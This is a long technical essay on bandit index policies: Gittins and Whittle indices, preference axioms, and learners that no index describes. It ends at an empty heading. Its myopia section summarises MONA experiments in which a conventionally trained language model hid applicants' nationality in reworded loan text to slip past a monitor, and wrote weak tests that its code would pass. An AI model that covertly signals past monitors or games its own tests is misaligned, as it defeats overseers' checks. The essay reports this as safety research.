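If the gambler has several arms, each with its own prevailing charge, he still can't expect a profit overall, because he can't expect one from any single arm. So under any policy, his expected rewards are at most his expected charges.

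The next step is to find the policy that pays the most in charges. Each arm has a sequence of charges that never rises, and playing other arms doesn't alter it, so the gambler only decides how to interleave the sequences. In Weber's example, one arm's charges are 10, 10, 9, 5, 5, 3 and the other's are 20, 15, 7, 4, 2, 2. Since early payments count for more, the discounted total is largest when he always pays the highest charge available, as the index policy does. He then pays 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, and so on.

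The index policy also breaks even. A gambler falls short only if he leaves an arm while its index is above its charge, when he could still expect a profit from it. A gambler who follows the index never does this, because he stays with an arm until its index falls below the level it had when he started playing it. His rewards therefore equal his charges. Since those charges are the largest possible, and no policy can earn more than the charges it pays, no other policy can earn more than his.

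### Looking one step ahead is not enough

Unlike a one-step forecast, the index is far-sighted. Scully and Terenin show this with Pandora's problem, in which a searcher pays to open boxes and keeps one prize at the end. She has already found a prize of 10. Box 1 contains a prize of 14 with probability 1/2 and is otherwise empty. Box 2 contains a prize of 18 with probability 1/5 and is otherwise empty. Each box costs 1 to open.

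If she could open only one more box, she should choose box 1, which improves her position by 1 on average, against 0.6 for box 2. But she can open the other box if the first is empty. Starting with box 2 is then worth 11.4, against 11.3 for starting with box 1, so she should open box 2 first. The Gittins index of a box is the prize in hand at which she would be indifferent between opening the box and stopping. It is 12 for box 1 and 13 for box 2, so the index correctly ranks box 2 first.

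The searcher must open a box before she can take its prize. The decision-maker in Hay and colleagues' example could also take an option without inspecting it, and the best option to inspect first depended on a third option's value. The theorem does not apply to that example because it covers only arms that a learner can either play or leave alone, and each option there allows two actions.

### When the premises fail

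The arms must be independent. If the busker also learns something about the Market from a day at the Bridge, no index computed from the Market's own record is guaranteed to give the right answer. Scully and Terenin report, however, that Gittins-style rules still perform well in some problems with correlated arms.

Discounting must be geometric, meaning that each round counts for the same fraction of the one before. Delaying an arm by a week then scales down all its rewards by the same factor and leaves its best stopping rule unchanged. A fixed deadline breaks this property. Suppose a freelancer has three days left and gets paid only for finished jobs. Job X takes three days and pays €1,200, job Y takes two days and pays €900, and job Z takes one day and pays €500. If her only options are X and Y, or X and Z, she should do X. With all three available, she should do Y and Z for €1,400. An index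 that ranks X above Y and above Z also ranks it first among all three, so no index can be right in all three cases, even one that takes account of the days remaining.

The learner must also play one arm at a time. Suppose the busker and a partner can cover two engagements a day. Two engagements pay €12 once, and a third pays €10 on each of two days but can't be done twice on the same day. Choosing the two highest indices means taking both €12 engagements today, which leaves one of the pair idle on the next two days. The discounted total is 24 + 9 + 8.1 = €41.10. Starting the third engagement today alongside one of the €12 engagements gives 22 + 19.8 = €41.80.

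Finally, switching arms must carry no penalty. Suppose the numbers in Weber's example of interleaved sequences are rewards. After the 9, the index policy moves to the second arm for the 7, returns to the first for two 5s, and moves again for the 4. Taking the two 5s before the 7 loses only 0.38 in discounted reward and saves two moves, so if each move subtracts even 1 from the reward, the index policy is no longer best. A learner who is penalized for moving needs to treat her current arm differently from the others. Once she leaves it, playing it again carries a penalty, so its state has changed while it was idle.

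### Whittle's index for arms that change while idle

Arms that change when nobody plays them are called restless. Peter Whittle extended the index to them by imagining a subsidy for every round in which the learner doesn't play an arm. The arm's index is the subsidy at which playing it and not playing it are equally good.

Suppose the crowd at a pitch tires of the busker. The pitch pays €12 if she stayed away the day before and nothing otherwise. After a day of rest, its Whittle index is 12. After a day of playing, its index is −10.80, because she would pay up to 0.9 × 12 to rest the pitch and have €12 available tomorrow. After a day away, the index rises from −10.80 to 12 without a visit, which the strict definition rules out.

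Whittle's index exists only if, as the subsidy rises, resting the arm becomes the best choice in more states and never in fewer. Niño-Mora (2022), in *Multi-gear bandits, partial conservation laws, and indexability*, calls arms with this property indexable and develops ways to check for it. Even when every arm is indexable, following the index is only a heuristic, since finding the best policy for many restless arms is computationally intractable. Niño-Mora lists applications where the heuristic has worked well, including sensor scheduling, setting priorities for medical treatments, and bandits with switching costs.

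Following the Whittle index can also go badly wrong. Suppose a fair will pay the busker €10, but only today, and a café will pay her €12 once, on any day she likes. She has no other work. The Whittle indices are 10 and 12, so she goes to the café and misses the fair. If she had gone to the fair today and the café tomorrow, her earnings would have been worth €10 + €10.80 = €20.80, because €12 tomorrow is worth €10.80 today. The index assumes that a day of her time always has the same price, but she has two uses for today and only one for tomorrow.

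### Deriving an index from preferences

The Gittins theorem assumes an agent who maximises expected discounted reward. *Schedules and Prioritization* (Chen and Urgun, 2026) starts instead from a person's preferences over single projects, such as revising a paper or getting a roof repaired. Each project has its own clock, which moves only when she works on that project.

Their first axioms concern projects with no uncertainty, and imply that she ranks these by discounted utility. A second group concerns projects that can branch. She must be willing to swap one continuation for another that she considers equally good, and making every branch better must not make the project worse. Together these axioms imply that she values a project as

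$$u(\text{now})+\beta\,\rho(v_1,v_2,\dots),$$

where $v_1, v_2,\dots$ are the values of its possible continuations and $\rho$ combines them into one number. For an ordinary expected-utility agent, $\rho$ is a probability-weighted average, but the axioms allow many other rules.

To compare projects by a single number, she needs a price for a day of her time that means the same thing in each. Chen and Urgun ensure this with an axiom they call common-tail compensation. Suppose she is indifferent between €9 today and €10 tomorrow. If both are then followed by the same uncertain future, such as a contract that may lead to further work, the axiom requires her to remain indifferent. In the formula, adding an amount $c$ to every possible continuation must add exactly $c$ to $\rho$.

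Some people who seem reasonable violate this. Suppose someone values an uncertain prospect by averaging the square roots of its possible values and squaring the result. An even chance of 0 or 100 is worth 25 to her. Adding 10 to both outcomes raises its value by 21.6, to 46.6. When she also holds that prospect, she is no longer indifferent and prefers the €10 tomorrow, because it protects her from ending up with nothing.

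The axiom allows several kinds of agent who don't maximise expected utility. A max-min agent considers a set of plausible probabilities and judges each project by the least favourable one. An agent with variational preferences does something similar, but penalises less plausible probabilities. A rank-dependent agent gives extra weight to the best or worst branches.

Chen and Urgun then add a calendar constraint, under which exactly one project advances each day while the others stay where they are. They prove that every agent who satisfies the axioms should always advance the project with the highest index, which is the lowest daily price of her time at which she would put the project on hold. For expected-utility agents, this is the Gittins index.

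The theorem fails for max-min agents. In one small counterexample, project 1 pays nothing on its first day and then either 10 once or 6 on each of two days. The agent assumes whichever is worse for her. Project 2 pays 4.2 once, and $\beta$ is 0.9. By Chen and Urgun's definition, the indices are 3.79 and 4.2, so she should start with project 2. But by their equation for the projects' combined value, starting with project 1 is worth 12.40 and starting with project 2 only 12.30.

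This is because the worst outcome depends on her other projects. At a price of 3.79 a day, receiving 6 twice is worse than receiving 10 once, because it takes two days. With project 2 waiting, receiving 10 once is worse, since her total is then 13.78, compared with 14.80 if she receives 6 twice. Chen and Urgun tried to avoid such links by confining the uncertainty to each project separately, but the agent still judges a project's branches by the value of everything that remains. Judging by the worst branch is also an extreme case of variational and rank-dependent preferences, so the theorem can't hold for all agents with those preferences either.

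Earlier work on cautious agents had the same difficulty. *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty* (2019) discusses a robust index by Caro and Gupta that doesn't solve the full worst-case problem, because the imagined adversary can respond to the state of all the arms. The paper shows that this index is optimal only under a different criterion. According to *Robust Gittins for Stochastic Scheduling* (2025), Kim and Lim's robust index for bandits is also suboptimal, although it beat the ordinary Gittins index in their experiments. Index rules may therefore be good approximations for cautious agents, but the exact result is secure only for agents that maximise expected utility.

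### Three meanings of "myopic"

People call an agent myopic if it chooses the option with the highest current index, if it values only its immediate reward, or if its training rewarded it one step at a time. An agent can have any of these properties without the others.

The busker who tries the Harbour chooses by index but cares about the whole future. The myopic seller studied by Harrison and colleagues cares only about revenue from the next customer, but she does not choose by an index that values each option from its own history alone.

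Training adds a further complication. In reinforcement learning, a system adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward, and ordinarily it learns to sacrifice reward now for more later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, changed this because a system can also learn multi-step tricks that earn high reward in ways its designers don't want and may not notice. Their method trains the system to choose the action $a$ that maximises

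$$r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)$$

in situation $s$. The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing how it actually turns out. The training looks only one step ahead, and the foresight comes from the overseer. This resembles the Gittins index in that the final choice is greedy and the concern for the future lies in the number being maximised.

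One test of MONA used simulated loan applications. A language model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it, and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the training data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow agreed with it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, which passed the nationality on to the second step without alerting the monitor. Under MONA, the model didn't learn to do this, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

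In another experiment, the model wrote test cases for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write correct test cases that almost any program would pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own test cases but wrote better programs. These tasks had only two steps and used a small language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. The only longer task was a toy grid world.

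The hidden signalling came back when Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on how a frozen copy of the model would finish the loan task. The method also does not prevent tricks that need only one step, such as flattering the user.

Training an agent one step at a time doesn't guarantee that it values only the next step. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models trained to predict one token at a time still write coherent paragraphs. They claim only that MONA removes the training incentive for multi-step tricks, and accept that a model may still pursue them for other reasons. *Open Problems with Myopia* also distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, and says that nobody has a precise account of the latter.

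An agent that values only its current reward can still behave as if it cared about the future. In one example from *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing a button gives the agent 1 point now but takes away 10 at every step after the thousandth. An agent that doesn't know which step it is on will refrain if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past the thousandth. It refrains to protect its current reward, but to an observer it would seem to be giving up a point now to spare its later selves.

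### What choices reveal about foresight

Suppose an observer sees the busker choose the Harbour over a sure €12. If the busker thinks the odds are even and wants only money, her discount factor must be above 1/3. But she would make the same choice if she cared about nothing after today and thought the Harbour was more than 60% likely to pay. A learner who doesn't plan, but adds €3 to the average of any pitch she hasn't tried, would also choose the Harbour.

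An observer may be unable to tell these explanations apart even with a long record. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds* (2019) proves, for normally distributed beliefs, that a very patient agent's Gittins index is almost the same as a high percentile of her beliefs about the arm's mean. Bayes-UCB uses such a percentile as its index without calculating any future rewards, so an observer who sees only a learner's choices could easily mistake a very patient agent for one using Bayes-UCB, or the reverse.

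The observer can distinguish a far-sighted busker from the other learners by changing the future and leaving the present as it is. On the last day of the season, a far-sighted busker with even odds goes to the Bridge, because what she might learn at the Harbour is now useless. The observer could also tell her that a friend is trying the Harbour today and will report back this evening. She then has no reason to spend the day finding out for herself, and should take the €12. The optimist and the learner with the fixed €3 bonus would still go to the Harbour in both cases.

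Both tests assume that the observer knows what the agent values. *Open Problems with Myopia* notes that without this assumption, any sequence of actions fits some myopic utility function, since we can always suppose that the agent enjoyed each action for its own sake. Passing the tests shows only that the agent responds to the usefulness of information. A system trained one step at a time by an overseer who rewards useful exploration could learn to pass them, even if the overseer did all the planning.

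## Learners that no index describes

An index policy gives each arm a number, computes it from that arm's own history, and always plays the arm with the highest number. Many standard learning rules break at least one of these conditions. Some become index policies after a small change, such as adding random noise to the index or letting it use more information. But each change makes the model compatible with more behaviour and so harder to disprove.

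### Choosing at random

Under the strict definition, a learner with the same records always makes the same choice. The ε-greedy rule breaks this condition because, with probability ε, it picks an arm at random, possibly the leading one. With ε = 0.1 and three arms, the leading arm gets 93.3% of the choices and the other two get 3.3% each, even if one is nearly as good as the leader and the other is terrible.

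The softmax rule, also called Boltzmann exploration, makes the chance of choosing an arm depend on how good it looks:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta\hat\mu_a}}{\sum_b e^{\beta\hat\mu_b}}\,.$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the learner favours arms with higher averages. With $\beta=10$ and averages of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the learner chooses the arms 72%, 27% and 1% of the time.

An observer can tell the two rules apart by fixing two arms, adding or removing others, and checking whether the odds between the two change, a test recommended in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026). Under softmax, the odds between arms averaging 0.6 and 0.5 are always $e^{1}$, or 2.7 to 1. Under ε-greedy with ε = 0.1, they are 19 to 1 with only those two arms, 28 to 1 with a worse third arm, and 1 to 1 with a better one.

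Softmax and ε-greedy are both index policies with noise added. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) explains that a learner gets exactly the softmax probabilities by adding an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution, which is skewed, to each $\beta\hat\mu_a$ and choosing the highest total. For ε-greedy, the learner can toss one biased coin per round and, with probability ε, replace every arm's index with a random number.

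Once the index includes noise, no single choice can refute the model, and the observer has to estimate probabilities from many choices. Pitis points out that the observer can then infer only the product of $\beta$ and the scale of the rewards, so a learner who chooses erratically looks the same as one who cares little about the rewards.

Adding a new arm never makes an index policy more likely to choose an old one, however noisy the indices are, provided the noise doesn't depend on which arms are available. For any given draw of the noise, either the new arm has the highest index and is chosen, or the choice stays the same. So if a learner chooses an old arm more often after a new one appears, this kind of noise can't explain it.

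Softmax also explores poorly. If $\beta$ stays at 10 and two arms differ by 0.1, the learner chooses the worse one 27% of the time even when it knows both means exactly. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that $\beta$ must eventually grow at least as fast as $\ln t/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the arms. But on some problems, a learner whose $\beta$ exceeds $2\ln t$ from the first round can get stuck on the worse arm, and its regret grows in proportion to $T$. Their example has the same form as the earlier one with a safe arm whose reward is 0.5. They fixed the problem by adding Gumbel noise to each arm's average and scaling it by $1/\sqrt{n_a}$. Like an exploration bonus, this noise is larger for arms with fewer plays.

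Exp3, a related algorithm for rewards that an opponent may control, also breaks the own-history condition. It applies softmax to estimated total rewards, dividing each reward by the learner's probability of choosing that arm. A reward of 1 counts as 2 if that probability was one half and as 10 if it was one tenth, which makes up for the rounds when the learner chose other arms. According to *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024), Exp3 also lowers its learning rate, which acts as $\beta$, in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$.

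The probability of choosing an arm depends on the other arms' rewards, so two arms with identical rewards can have different estimates. The learner can restore the own-history condition by storing the probability with each reward, and adding Gumbel noise to each arm's value accounts for the random choice. But an observer who sees only choices and rewards would have to reconstruct those probabilities from every arm's history.

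### Thompson sampling

Thompson's 1933 strategy is a borderline case. In each round, the learner draws a value for each arm from its posterior distribution for that arm's mean, and plays the arm with the highest value. If the learner's beliefs about the arms are independent, each draw depends only on that arm's own history, so the strategy is an index policy with a random index.

Suppose the learner's beliefs about two arms are normal, with means $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. The difference between the draws is then also normal, with mean $Q_1-Q_2$ and variance $\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2$. The learner chooses arm 1 when this difference is positive, which has probability

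$$P(\text{arm 1})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{Q_1-Q_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With estimates of 0.6 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, the learner chooses arm 1 about 67% of the time. A learner who adds two standard deviations to each estimate has indices of 0.8 and 0.9, and always chooses arm 2.

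Wang, Lak and colleagues (2024) contrast the two rules in *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration*. Uncertainty about an arm makes the second learner more likely to choose it, but only makes the Thompson learner's choice more random. With two arms, the Thompson learner always favours the one with the higher estimate, but Wang and colleagues note that this is not guaranteed with three.

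For example, suppose we add a third arm with a known mean of 0.8. Arm 1's draw exceeds 0.8 only 2.3% of the time, while arm 2's exceeds it 6.7% of the time because its distribution is wider. The learner now chooses arm 2 more often than arm 1, although neither arm's record has changed. The third arm can't affect which of the other two ranks higher in any single set of draws, but it can affect how often each is chosen. Both are chosen less often than before, as a noisy index requires, so a reversal like this doesn't rule out such an index.

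Wang and colleagues also describe a hybrid rule with the choice probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\gamma\,\frac{Q_1-Q_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}+\theta(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)\right),$$

where $\gamma$ and $\theta$ are constants. They point out that no set of separate utilities for the arms produces this formula. If each arm had its own bonus and its own noise, total uncertainty would reduce the effect of the bonuses as well as the effect of the estimates. In the hybrid rule it reduces only the latter.

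### Rewards that carry news about other arms

Some learners, such as the greedy learner in the model of Mersereau and colleagues, know that the arms are related. In that model, arm $\ell$ has mean $\eta_\ell+u_\ell Z$, where $Z$ is unknown and the same for every arm. If no $u_\ell$ is zero, the learner finds the best arm, because a reward $x$ from any arm $\ell$ gives an estimate of $Z$, $(x-\eta_\ell)/u_\ell$.

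Suppose tourists favour one side of the river each season, so the Bridge pays an average of $11+Z$ euros a day and the Market pays $11-Z$. The busker starts at the Bridge, then averages her readings of $Z$ and goes to the pitch that looks better.

| Day | Goes to | Tips | Reading of $Z$ | Average reading | Bridge estimate | Market estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bridge | €8 | −3 | −3 | €8 | €14 |
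| 2 | Market | €9 | +2 | −0.5 | €10.50 | €11.50 |
| 3 | Market | €8 | +3 | +0.67 | €11.67 | €10.33 |

On day 4 she returns to the Bridge. A learner who kept separate averages would have €8 for the Bridge and €8.50 for the Market, and so would stay at the Market.

Her estimate for the Bridge rose from €8 to €11.67 without another visit, so her bad first day there did no lasting harm. The variance of the error in the average reading shrinks at least in proportion to $1/t$, whichever arms the learner plays. The learner's estimate of $Z$ therefore converges to the truth under any policy, even one that never tries to explore, as Mersereau and colleagues proved. For any fixed value of $Z$, the greedy learner's total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it plays. If $Z$ has a prior with a bounded density, total regret averaged over that prior grows no faster than $\ln T$, at a rate that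 doesn't depend on the number of arms.

An observer can detect such a learner by watching two arms that it isn't playing. If their order depends on the latest reward from a third arm, no own-history index describes the learner, even one that includes the round number. The observer could replace the separate records with a shared estimate of $Z$, and the learner would again be choosing the highest of several numbers. But this requires knowing how the learner assumes the arms are related. If the observer can choose the values of $u_\ell$ afterwards to fit the data, they can explain many different changes in an idle arm's ranking.

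With related arms, the best learner may play an arm it knows to be bad. *The End of Optimism?* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2016) gives an example with three arms. With one choice of its constants, the means are $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and $0.99\,\theta_1+0.02\,\theta_2$. The learner knows these formulas but not $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$. The true values are $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=0$, so the means are 1, 0 and 0.99.

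Arm 3 would be better than arm 1 only if $\theta_2$ were more than half of $\theta_1$. Playing arm 2 quickly shows that it isn't, whereas comparing arms 1 and 3 directly means detecting a difference of 0.01. Each play of arm 2 gives up a full point of reward, but having the arm available reduces the lowest achievable long-run regret from $200\ln T$ to about $8\ln T$. Once arm 2 is clearly inferior, a learner using upper confidence bounds or Thompson sampling plays it too rarely to benefit much from it. Lattimore and Szepesvári proved that no algorithm based on either idea always achieves the lowest possible regret in linear problems, and that the gap can be arbitrarily large.

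### Rules for dropping an arm

Successive elimination uses an upper and a lower confidence bound for each arm. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes a two-armed version in which the learner alternates between the arms until one arm's upper bound falls below the other's lower bound, and then plays only the other.

*A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk* (2022) compares the elimination rule with UCB, which can use the same confidence intervals. Suppose two arms have averages of 0.6 and 0.5 after 20 plays each, with intervals of 0.4–0.8 and 0.3–0.7. A UCB learner plays the first arm because its upper bound is higher. The elimination learner plays whichever arm is next in turn because the intervals still overlap.

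Explore-then-commit rules also alternate and then settle on one arm. If the learner fixes the number of trials in advance, the rule is a strict index policy, as the risk-averse version was. But *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) gives a more general definition, which lets the learner decide when to stop alternating based on the results.

Suppose the learner alternates between two arms, starting with arm 1, and commits to an arm once that arm's total is at least 2 higher than the other's after both have been played equally often. The table shows the learner's next choice for four combinations of the arms' records.

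| | Arm 2 has paid 0 | Arm 2 has paid 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 has paid 2, 0, 0 | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |
| Arm 1 has paid 1, 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 1 |

In the top left, the learner committed to arm 1 after the first pair of rewards, 2 and 0. In the other three cases it is still alternating. If each record had its own index, the top row would mean that arm 2's index is higher after "1, 1" than after "0", and the bottom row would mean the opposite, so no strict index policy can make these four choices.

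Under a looser definition, an arm's index may also use the round number. With two arms, the index can then reflect how often the learner has played the other arm, because every round not spent on one arm was spent on the other. An index with this information can reproduce this learner, so the table would no longer be evidence against an index.

Committing also reduces reward. For normally distributed rewards with variance 1 and an unknown difference $\Delta$ between the means, Garivier and colleagues proved that the best explore-then-commit rule has a regret of about $4\ln T/\Delta$ in long games, twice that of the best rules that never have to commit. When the learner knows $\Delta$, the regret is about $4\ln T/\Delta$ with a fixed number of exploratory trials, $\ln T/\Delta$ if the learner chooses when to stop exploring, and $\ln T/(2\Delta)$ without commitment. The definition has to require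 strict alternation between the options before the commitment. Otherwise, as *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) observes, an ordinary index policy that never stopped exploring would count as an explore-then-commit rule.

Another family of learners compares arms on equal amounts of data. *Sub-sampling for Efficient Non-Parametric Bandit Exploration* (2020) describes learners that compare each challenger with a sub-sample of the leading arm's rewards and may play several arms in one round. The size of the sub-sample depends on how often the learner has played the challenger, so the leader has no single score.

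### Policy-gradient learners

A policy-gradient learner adjusts its choice probabilities directly, without estimating any arm's mean. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studies a version in which each arm $a$ has a preference $\theta_a$, and softmax turns the preferences into probabilities $\pi_a$. After playing arm $a$ and receiving reward $r$, the learner adds $\eta(1-\pi_a)r$ to $\theta_a$ and subtracts $\eta\,\pi_b\,r$ from $\theta_b$ for every other arm $b$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

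Suppose the probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the learning rate is 0.5, and the learner plays arm 1 and receives a reward of 1. Arm 1's preference rises by 0.4, arm 2's falls by 0.3 and arm 3's falls by 0.1. The odds between arms 2 and 3 drop from 3 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1, although the learner played neither. If the learner instead applied softmax with a fixed $\beta$ to each arm's own average, a reward from arm 1 would leave those odds unchanged. Adding noise doesn't turn the preferences into indices, because each preference depends on the rewards from all the arms.

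Bad arms can therefore affect the choice between good ones. The increases and decreases always cancel out, so when the preferences for bad arms fall, those for good arms must rise. If two good arms are nearly equal, one of them may get ahead by luck. The learner then plays it more often, which raises its preference further. By the time the learner has all but stopped playing the bad arms, it may be playing one of the two good arms almost exclusively, and that arm may be the worse one. Lattimore calls this picking a winner at random.

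With only two arms, a learning rate slightly below the difference between their means, $\Delta$, is small enough to avoid the problem. If there are also many bad arms, the rate may have to be as small as a multiple of $\Delta^2$. For a difference of 0.1, this means a multiple of 0.01 instead of nearly 0.1. Lattimore proved that above this level, regret on some problems is proportional to the length of the game, even for very long games. However, *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves that a learner of this type eventually converges to the best arm at any constant learning rate. Both papers analyse a continuous-time approximation of the algorithm.

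### Contexts and states

A doctor who prescribes one drug to younger patients and another to older ones has no single ranking of the two drugs. An observer who ignored age would see the doctor's choice change while the records stayed the same. The simplest way to fix the model is to keep a separate record for each combination of drug and age group and apply the usual index within the patient's group. Two drugs and ten age groups would require twenty records, and each would have less data for testing the model. If the observer defined the groups so narrowly that each contained only one patient, the model would fit any series of prescriptions.

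Learners are harder to describe with an index when their choices affect which state comes next. A doctor may avoid the drug with the best record because it would rule out surgery next month, which the drug's past rewards don't show. Adding the patient's condition to the record isn't enough, because the drug's value now also depends on what the doctor plans to do afterwards. The index would have to take account of that plan too.

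### Options valued against their rivals

A learner can give every arm a score and choose the highest without following an index policy. *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook, 2016) studies a rule that treats each play as the last chance to learn. An arm's score is its estimated mean plus $H$ times the expected increase in the highest estimated mean from playing that arm once more. Without discounting, $H$ is the number of rounds left after this one.

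Suppose each play either succeeds or fails. The learner estimates arm 1's success rate at 1/3, on evidence worth three plays, and arm 2's at 1/4, on evidence worth four. A failure on arm 1 would lower its estimate to 1/4, equal to arm 2's. No result from arm 1 can therefore make arm 2 the better choice, so arm 1 gets no bonus. A success on arm 2, which has probability 1/4, would raise its estimate to 2/5, which is 1/15 above arm 1's. Arm 2's bonus is therefore $H \times \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{15} = H/60$.

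When more than five rounds remain after this one, the learner plays arm 2, although arm 1 has a higher estimate and the learner knows less about it. Edwards and colleagues note that a Gittins learner would never do this. If arm 1's estimate were 2/5 or higher, arm 2's bonus would be zero, even if arm 2's record were the same.

Sometimes an arm has no reward record of its own. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes duelling bandits, in which the learner picks two arms and learns only which gave the higher reward. An arm that wins seven of ten comparisons is more impressive if the other arms were strong, so the learner needs to know which arms they were.

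A rational learner may need this kind of comparison because, as in an example from Hay and colleagues, the best option to inspect first can depend on a third option. Option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5, option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and option 3 has a known value $\lambda$. Each inspection subtracts 0.2 from the payoff, and the learner takes one option after it stops inspecting.

Suppose she inspects option 1 first. Half the time it is worth 1.5 and she takes it, because inspecting option 2 as well would gain only 0.125 on average. Otherwise she takes option 2 without inspecting it, expecting 1. This plan is worth

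$$\tfrac12(1.5+1)-0.2=1.05 .$$

Now suppose she inspects option 2 first. Half the time it is worth 1.75 and she takes it. Otherwise the best value she can be sure of is $m$, the larger of 0.25 and $\lambda$. As long as $m$ is below 1.1, she should then inspect option 1, which gives her $\tfrac12(1.5+m)-0.2$ on average. The whole plan is worth

$$\tfrac12\Big(1.75+\tfrac12(1.5+m)-0.2\Big)-0.2=0.95+\frac m4 .$$

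The two plans are equally good at $\lambda=0.4$. She should inspect option 1 first when $\lambda$ is lower than this, and option 2 first when it is between 0.4 and 1.35. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.65, she can improve the first plan by also inspecting option 2 after a bad result for option 1, but the plan is then worth $0.8875+\lambda/4$, which is still less than the second plan. At 1.35 and above, she should take option 3 without inspecting anything.

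No index policy can switch in this way, because raising $\lambda$ would change only the index for stopping, not the indices for the two inspections. Noise doesn't help either, because a higher index for stopping could only make both inspections less frequent, whereas the right policy goes from never inspecting option 2 first to always inspecting it first.

The index could instead include the value of the best alternative, as the score of Edwards and colleagues does. But if each arm's index may use every arm's record, every deterministic rule fits the definition, because the observer can give an index of 1 to the arm the learner would choose and 0 to the others. Such an index is testable only if something else restricts it, such as the requirement of Banihashem and colleagues that it stay close to the arm's average.

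### Learners who anticipate the steerer

Here, a strategic learner is one that chooses partly to influence how a steerer will treat it later. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, model such a learner as an agent facing a "principal", who acts first in each round and learns from the agent's responses. The agent knows the principal's learning algorithm and maximises its own discounted future payoff, so it may choose a worse option now to mislead the principal and do better later. *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* (2024) gives the example of a worker who underperforms on low-paying contracts so that the employer will raise the pay.

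Other papers use "myopic" differently. In *Strategic Decision-Making in the Presence of Information Asymmetry* (2022), agents are both strategic and myopic, because they distort what the principal observes to gain in the current round. The agent in *Learning to Lead* (2025) looks ahead, but the paper measures the principal's performance against what the principal could achieve with a myopic agent.

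Suppose the council wants the busker to play at the Market, which pays €10 a day, instead of the Bridge, which pays €12. It offers her €2.50 for each day at the Market, and she knows that if she refuses once, it will permanently raise the offer to €5. If she cares only about today, she accepts, since €12.50 is more than €12. If she values each day's money at 90% of the previous day's, accepting from the start is worth €125 in total. Refusing on the first day gets her €12 and then €15 a day, which is worth €147, so she refuses.

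The council can't tell from the refusal alone whether she is bargaining or has a low opinion of the Market. It could find out by committing to offering €2.50 whatever she does. A busker who was bargaining would then accept, while one who had underestimated the Market would still refuse.

The council could also respond more slowly. Refusing costs her 50 cents today and gains her €22.50 if the higher offer starts tomorrow. If the council waits another 37 days before raising the offer, that gain is worth less than 50 cents to her now, and she accepts. Haghtalab and colleagues prove a general version for payoffs between 0 and 1. If the principal learns of each choice only after $D$ rounds, an agent with discount factor $\gamma$ gives up at most $\gamma^D/(1-\gamma)$ in any round to influence the principal. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a delay of 50 rounds, that is about 0.05. The drawback is that the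 principal has to learn from older information.

For the busker, the Market is a restless arm, because its pay changes while she stays away. If the council's response depends only on what she does at the Market, an index like Whittle's can sometimes describe her behaviour, but it has to include her beliefs about how the council will respond. An observer who doesn't know those beliefs could explain almost any refusal by supposing she expected a better offer.

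## How well index models fit people and language models

Researchers test whether a person follows an index by fitting formulas to a record of her choices and rewards and checking which formula best predicts her next choice. The same method works for language models, which can play a bandit game by reading the record and replying with an arm. A good fit doesn't show how the learner decides, because different calculations can lead to the same choices.

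### Testing a formula against a record

In a task that the psychologist Samuel Gershman published in 2018, 45 people each played 20 short games with two arms and ten rounds. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, later gave the same task to language models. Each arm's mean came from a normal distribution centred on 0 with a variance of 100, and rewards varied around that mean with a variance of 10. After $n$ rewards averaging $\bar r$, a Bayesian learner who knows these figures has the following estimate $Q$ and uncertainty $\sigma$ (the standard deviation of its belief about the mean):

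$$Q=\frac{n}{n+0.1}\,\bar r\,,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{10}{n+0.1}}\,.$$

Suppose a player has tried the left arm three times, averaging 6 points, and the right arm once, earning 5. The estimates are 5.8 for the left arm and 4.5 for the right, with standard deviations of 1.8 and 3.0. A greedy learner chooses the left arm, but a learner who adds two standard deviations to each estimate gets indices of 9.4 and 10.6 and chooses the right.

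People choose somewhat erratically, so a single choice is weak evidence for or against a formula. Researchers therefore use each formula to assign a probability to every choice, find the weights that make the whole record most probable, and compare the formulas, ideally on choices not used for fitting.

Researchers set the uncertainty in these formulas by calculating how uncertain an ideal learner would be. If the player forgets rewards or misjudges how much they vary, the formula's inputs are wrong, and it may fit her choices poorly even if she follows an index.

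### An uncertainty bonus or more randomness?

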